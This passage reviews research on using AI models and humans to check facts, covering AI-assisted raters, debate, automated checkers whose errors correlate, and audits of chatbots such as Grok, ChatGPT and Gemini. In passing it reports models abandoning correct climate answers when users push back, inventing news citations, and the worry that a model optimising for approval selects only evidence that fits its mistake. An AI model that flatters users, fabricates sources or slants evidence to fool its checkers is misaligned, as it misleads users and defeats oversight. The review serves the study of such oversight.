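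When AI models acted as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Groups of human judges reached 65.3% accuracy with weighted voting, but no group method significantly improved the models' accuracy.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed comparison of ways to help human checkers. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. The researchers trained a model to split each sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The model's verdicts matched those of specially trained human raters on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers, who could also search the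 web.

The researchers ran the model many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the model was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output for these difficult sentences. Without help, raters were 67.3% accurate. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. None of the six versions that included a claim-by-claim breakdown with reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score significantly changed accuracy overall. Raters who saw the breakdown, the reasoning and the verdict did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

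When raters saw only the quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly, and slightly, from 61.5% to 64.0%, on those it had misjudged. When they saw two opposing arguments, their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than with no help. The raters could not question either side, and the model had not been trained to debate.

A majority vote among people who had the quotations was 91.3% accurate on the full set. Practice may account for some of this accuracy, because people from earlier rounds could take part. In a later round with more experienced raters, quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate.

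Sending only doubtful cases to people also leaves the model's confident mistakes unchecked. The reported figures imply that the model made about 236 errors. The 280 sentences that people reviewed contained only about 111 of them, so more than half went unreviewed.

### Experts who audit an agent's findings

Subject experts also miss errors. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims they checked included 143 hidden tests, 120 of which the researchers had altered to make them wrong. The experts judged 60.8% of the tests correctly, compared with the 84% they would have scored by marking every claim as unsupported. Their score means they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors.

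The experts then reviewed a checking agent's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with them. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the experts' accuracy was 90.9%. Some of this gain may come from the experts looking at the same claims again.

In the first round, the agent was right about 104 of the test claims, and the experts' accuracy on these rose from 62% to 92%. On the 39 claims the agent got wrong, their accuracy fell from 59% to 49%. The experts were misled less often than Si and colleagues' participants, perhaps because they knew the subject and had already committed to an answer and given reasons for it. But when an expert and the agent had both been wrong, the review never corrected the mistake.

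### Models that check other models

A developer can run an automated checker before an answer reaches the user, or use its verdict as a reward in training. Huang and colleagues built one that reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, generates follow-up questions about each one and searches again if it doesn't find enough evidence. The table compares it with other checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. The last two percentages come from the paper's precision and recall figures, and the rejection rates are approximate.

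| Checker | Agreement with audited labels | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 60% | $0.21 |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 25% | $0.18 |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% | negligible |

SAFE rejected most unsupported claims, but it also rejected more than half of the supported ones, often because a short search extract didn't contain the evidence. GPT Researcher accepted almost every claim, so it was a much worse overseer than you would expect from its overall agreement. Checking ten claims together made DeepFact-Eval cheaper but less effective, mainly at catching errors.

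With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the experts' labels 87.2% of the time. But the experts had settled those labels after seeing findings from DeepFact-Eval, so the benchmark may favour it. On Factcheck-Bench, an outside dataset, it agreed with the labels 82.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of its accuracy to 93.0% after reviewing the disagreements. They reviewed only disagreements, so they would have missed cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label were both wrong.

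Automated checkers also seem weaker on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Evidence contradicted about one in five of the claims that human annotators could settle. All six models they tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on background details. Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim, so there is a strong incentive to rely on models.

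### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept a false claim:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. The share that both accept is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36.

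That correlation, 0.36, is the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, when they used one type of *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. The average between families was 0.26, which would lower the shared error in the example to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 5% of false claims would lower the shared error to 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one from a different family. In the actual tests, pairing models from different families made little difference: both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

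Using a larger panel of models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The best single model did about as well as the nine-model panel or better.

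*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, which is an unfavourable trend for oversight.

In these experiments, models judged fixed questions without searching, so the correlations may differ when one model checks another's answer on the web. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more alike when a model judges another model's writing. Searching could make the checker more independent if it finds evidence that the answering model didn't have. If both models read the same misleading page, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct.

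### Checking one answer in different ways

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about masks:

Cochrane reviewed 78 trials and could not show that mask programmes slow the spread of respiratory viruses. FactCheck.org examined the same evidence and concluded that masks don't work.

The first sentence is the earlier example of a claim that misleads even though all its parts are true, because few of the 78 trials tested mask programmes. The second sentence cites a real article for a conclusion the article doesn't reach. The table lists predictions of what each kind of check would find. The times and costs are only a rough guide because they come from the trials above, which used different tasks.

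| Check | False citation | Misleading figure | Time or cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the model's explanation | Missed if the explanation repeats the error | Probably missed | 1 minute |
| Read quotations the model selected | Caught if they include the article's conclusion | Missed unless they say what the trials tested | 2.5 to 4 minutes |
| Split the answer into claims and search for each | Probably caught | Probably passed as true | Negligible to about $1 |
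| Question two debating models | Caught if the opponent has read the article | Caught if the opponent knows what the trials tested | 11 minutes |
| Read laterally | Caught by opening the article | Probably caught, since the article describes the trials | Perhaps 2 to 5 minutes |

A checker who opened the cited article would find both problems. If the chatbot had cited only the Cochrane review, the checker would have to look for other coverage or read it closely enough to see how many of its trials were about masks. Claim decomposition would be the easiest method to automate, but it would tend to approve the first sentence.

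### Evidence that the model did not choose

The main objection to these protocols is that a checker who relies on evidence chosen by the model inherits the model's errors. A model that is wrong about a subject may select only the passages that fit its mistake, and one optimizing for approval has an even stronger incentive to do so. A careful overseer could then verify every quotation and still approve a false answer.

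The model may even invent its sources. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to support or rebut political claims with headlines from named news outlets. A news search found no similar headline for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 citations. The other two models did about as badly when they named a source. The search may have missed some real articles, and the models worked from prompts alone. Copying quotations directly from retrieved pages, as Jain and colleagues' system did, can prevent this kind of invention but not biased selection of quotations.

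Jain and colleagues' results are partial evidence against the objection. Raters who saw the quotations the model had chosen did no worse on the sentences it had misjudged, so a model can gather useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. However, those raters could also search for themselves, which may have kept them from being misled.

The stronger reply is that lateral reading brings in evidence the model did not choose. Huang and colleagues similarly argue for searching beyond a report's own references, since a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The human trial in *CANDY* modestly supports this. People with both web access and a model's help were 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate than people with the model's help alone, though each group had only 12 people. Background checks on publishers could add to this benefit, but only if they come from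 a separate search.

Searching beyond the model's evidence doesn't guarantee finding better evidence. Searching increased belief in false news in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, and Zhu and colleagues' checking agent may have found the planted documents again. Overseers therefore need a fact-checker's search skills as well as access to the web, and none of these oversight trials taught those skills. A direct test would train some overseers in lateral reading, give others only the model's evidence, and compare how many false answers each group approved.

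## Audits of chatbots that people use to check facts

In the oversight trials, researchers decided which model answered, what instructions it had and what evidence people saw. People who check facts with a chatbot use a product in which a company has already combined a model with a search tool and standing instructions. Outside auditors usually can't inspect those parts, so they ask the chatbot questions and grade its answers.

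### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the British charity released in autumn 2026, is the first of a planned series of assessments. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against five criteria:

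- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot names good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same from day to day and however the user words the question.
- **Civic responsibility:** the answer is balanced and does not spread misinformation.

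The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. But they repeatedly made subtler errors, such as presenting old figures and policies as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying in all four nations. They also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

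Asking a chatbot the same question every day is a good way to find inconsistency. If a chatbot answers correctly nine days out of ten, an audit that asks only once would record it as either right or wrong. Someone who asks on a day when it is wrong has no way of knowing that the answer is unusual.

### The same claim before and after a fact-check

Full Fact also tested chatbots on false claims in circulation, in a trial it reported in August 2026. From February, its reporters turned claims they were checking into neutral questions that a reader might ask. They put these questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their articles, and again once the articles were online.

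The charity Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and many entries cover several models. Grok appears in 23 of the first 33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, appears in seven. Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it tested, so these counts can't be turned into error rates. Of the 33 entries, 27 concern pictures or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted as real an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight.

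Publication often helped the models correct their mistakes. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they changed their answers on other claims. But in five of the 33 cases, at least one model repeated its mistake. In a sixth, Grok stopped misquoting Zohran Mamdani but made a new error, denying that he was mayor of New York.

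The trial had no comparison group of claims for which Full Fact published no article. Other outlets may have covered the same stories in the meantime, and the charity's benchmark shows that answers can change for no obvious reason. The citations are better evidence that the articles caused the change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected footage of a market fire as AI-generated. The footage was real, but it was from 2020 and had a false caption, so a user who believed the chatbot would have been right to distrust the post but mistaken about why.

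OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact reached the models through an interface for software developers, which may lack the instructions and tools of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the questions linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image or video, so a model may never have seen the material it was judging. Google said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have done before publication.

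### Foreign propaganda put to chatbots and search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access, and entered them in four search engines.

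An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened with a direct correction, accurately analysed the premise or its sources somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was rated a complete failure, and one that did only some was rated "muddled". The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise.

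NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only the times they failed to challenge a story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page of results repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often. The comparison favored the search engines, since one good link was enough to pass even if a reader would have clicked on another.

The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing offered a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

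All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. This matters because the older ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues tested rarely confirmed true headlines. Adding some surprising true stories would show whether the newer chatbots can tell true stories from false ones.

### Why chatbots did better here than with planted pages

A single planted page misled agents in *Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise* far more than the propaganda misled chatbots in NPR's test. The most likely reason is that NewsGuard had already identified and fact-checked the propaganda stories, some of which had been circulating for months before the researchers asked about them. A chatbot could therefore search for a story, find a fact-check of it, and repeat the verdict. In the planted-page experiments, the agent had to work out for itself that the page was wrong.

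The publishers also differ. Russian state media have a long public record that a model may remember from training or find in a search, but the publishers in *DRNoise* were invented and had no record.

When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It may have traced the figures to their original source, or copied the observation from an article whose author had traced them. Only the first would be source-tracing by the model, but the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

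Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, so the chatbot evidently had not confirmed that the original report existed. It did note in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation, but NPR did not count this as a debunking.

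NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Those sources may have misled it, or it may have cited them because little else was available on the harder stories.

### Stricter marking and higher failure rates

For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary news questions in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If the four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

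Sourcing was a bigger problem than accuracy in the study by the EBU and the BBC. Their companion toolkit lists invented links and wrongly attributed syndicated material among the faults. Wrong attribution makes it harder to notice when sources that seem to confirm each other are carrying the same story. The EBU reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study but cautions that the results aren't directly comparable. Companies have also released new models since 2025.

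Other audits have produced very different failure rates. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots spread false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI had experts judge 12,542 answers from four chatbots and found material flaws in 90% of those about the American midterm elections.

| Audit | Subject | What counted as a fault | Answers with a fault |
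| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | Foreign propaganda | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| NewsGuard | False claims in the news | Spreading the claim | 35% |
| EBU | General news | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| Forum AI | US midterm elections | A factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state outlet | 90% |

Most of this spread could come from differences in the questions and the marking. NPR ignored minor errors and judged the gist of each answer, while Forum AI counted an accurate answer as flawed if it leaned towards one party. The wording of questions also matters. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a researcher describes a test in which chatbots cited more Russian state media as the questions became more biased. It isn't possible to tell from these audits' figures whether chatbots are getting better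 or worse. That would require the same kinds of questions and the same marking from year to year.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within about a minute. Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 (cited in Wack and Warren, *Fact-check?*, 2026).

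Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and analysed those about posts that were still online and weren't replies. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. By contrast, Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the claims in a collection of published fact-checks from 39 organisations were rated true. A model that learned from these fact-checks to lean towards "false" would wrongly reject many of the posts that people ask Grok about.

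The 51.4% depends on Grok's own judgement, so it can't be used to measure Grok's accuracy. As a partial check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But both systems may rely on the same web pages, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that Grok's verdicts are correct.

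Renault and colleagues made a direct comparison with professionals by having three fact-checkers rate 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, the older Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% versus 59.3%). (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, cite about 54% from the same research group.) Because the professionals agreed so little, the test could hardly have distinguished a good checker from an excellent one.

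Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. The exact shares are less certain because a language model classified the answers, and the human check that Wack and Warren describe covered Grok's verdicts, not its sourcing. Even so, most users would have to start a new search to check an answer.

### AI-written Community Notes

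X's other correction system, Community Notes, is much slower. In Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3% of posts had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. X displays a note only when raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, so the system can't reassure people who doubt something true.

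X now lets developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. Li and Bakker ran one for three months (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

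On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by nearly as much. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, their estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, although they say that the advantage holds across the political spectrum. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54.4% of the rest.

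X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI writer, which had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes therefore tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings.

Helpfulness ratings don't establish accuracy, and no professional fact-checkers assessed these notes. Raters were more likely to praise the sources in AI notes than those in human notes. Among people who found fault with a note, however, similar shares called the AI notes (24.0%) and the human notes (22.6%) incorrect. They called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion. Fact-checkers start by deciding what deserves a check, but models tested on benchmarks are given claims that have already been selected.

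The two correction systems are also becoming less independent. Li and Bakker's note writer used Grok for its research, and 2.6% of the human-written notes cited Grok directly. A user who sees a note agreeing with Grok's reply may take it as a second opinion even when both came from Grok's searches. Li and Bakker also cite a May 2026 report by Alexios Mantzarlis that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes.

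### Asking for a second look

Caulfield told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. He recommends doing this almost every time. If he is right, the products can check more thoroughly than they normally do, but users have to ask them to.

The advice comes from Caulfield's own experience, and NPR's test did not compare first and second answers. A model asked to review its own answer may also approve it too readily.

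A follow-up can also make an answer worse. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change after users pushed back. Caulfield's follow-up asks for evidence without saying which answer the user wants, whereas the users in this research disputed correct answers. A model with sound verification habits would search again in both cases but change its answer only if it found better evidence.

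### If fact-checkers published less

Several results suggest that chatbots depend heavily on published fact-checks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested how well models judged claims with and without summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The best set-up had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across labels) of 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them. The researchers conclude that access to the right information limits the models more than reasoning does. But a summary of a fact-check largely gives away the verdict, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model could reach that verdict from original documents.

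Fact-checks can also help when a chatbot doesn't search the web. Wack told NPR that they may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. It would be hard to distinguish this improvement from the memorisation of verdicts, which complicates benchmarks. His working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

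If fact-checkers published less, chatbots would probably make more mistakes about new rumours. The questions Full Fact asked just before publication give some idea of which mistakes to expect. The effect on older claims could be smaller, because the existing articles would still be online and in training data. True claims might be affected least, since fact-checkers seldom confirm them.

None of these audits blocked a chatbot's access to published fact-checks while leaving the product otherwise working normally. With a company's help, auditors could ask about new claims, half of them true, and block fact-checkers' sites and copies of their articles in a random half of the searches. They would also need the search logs to see whether the chatbot looked for original documents when it couldn't find an existing fact-check.
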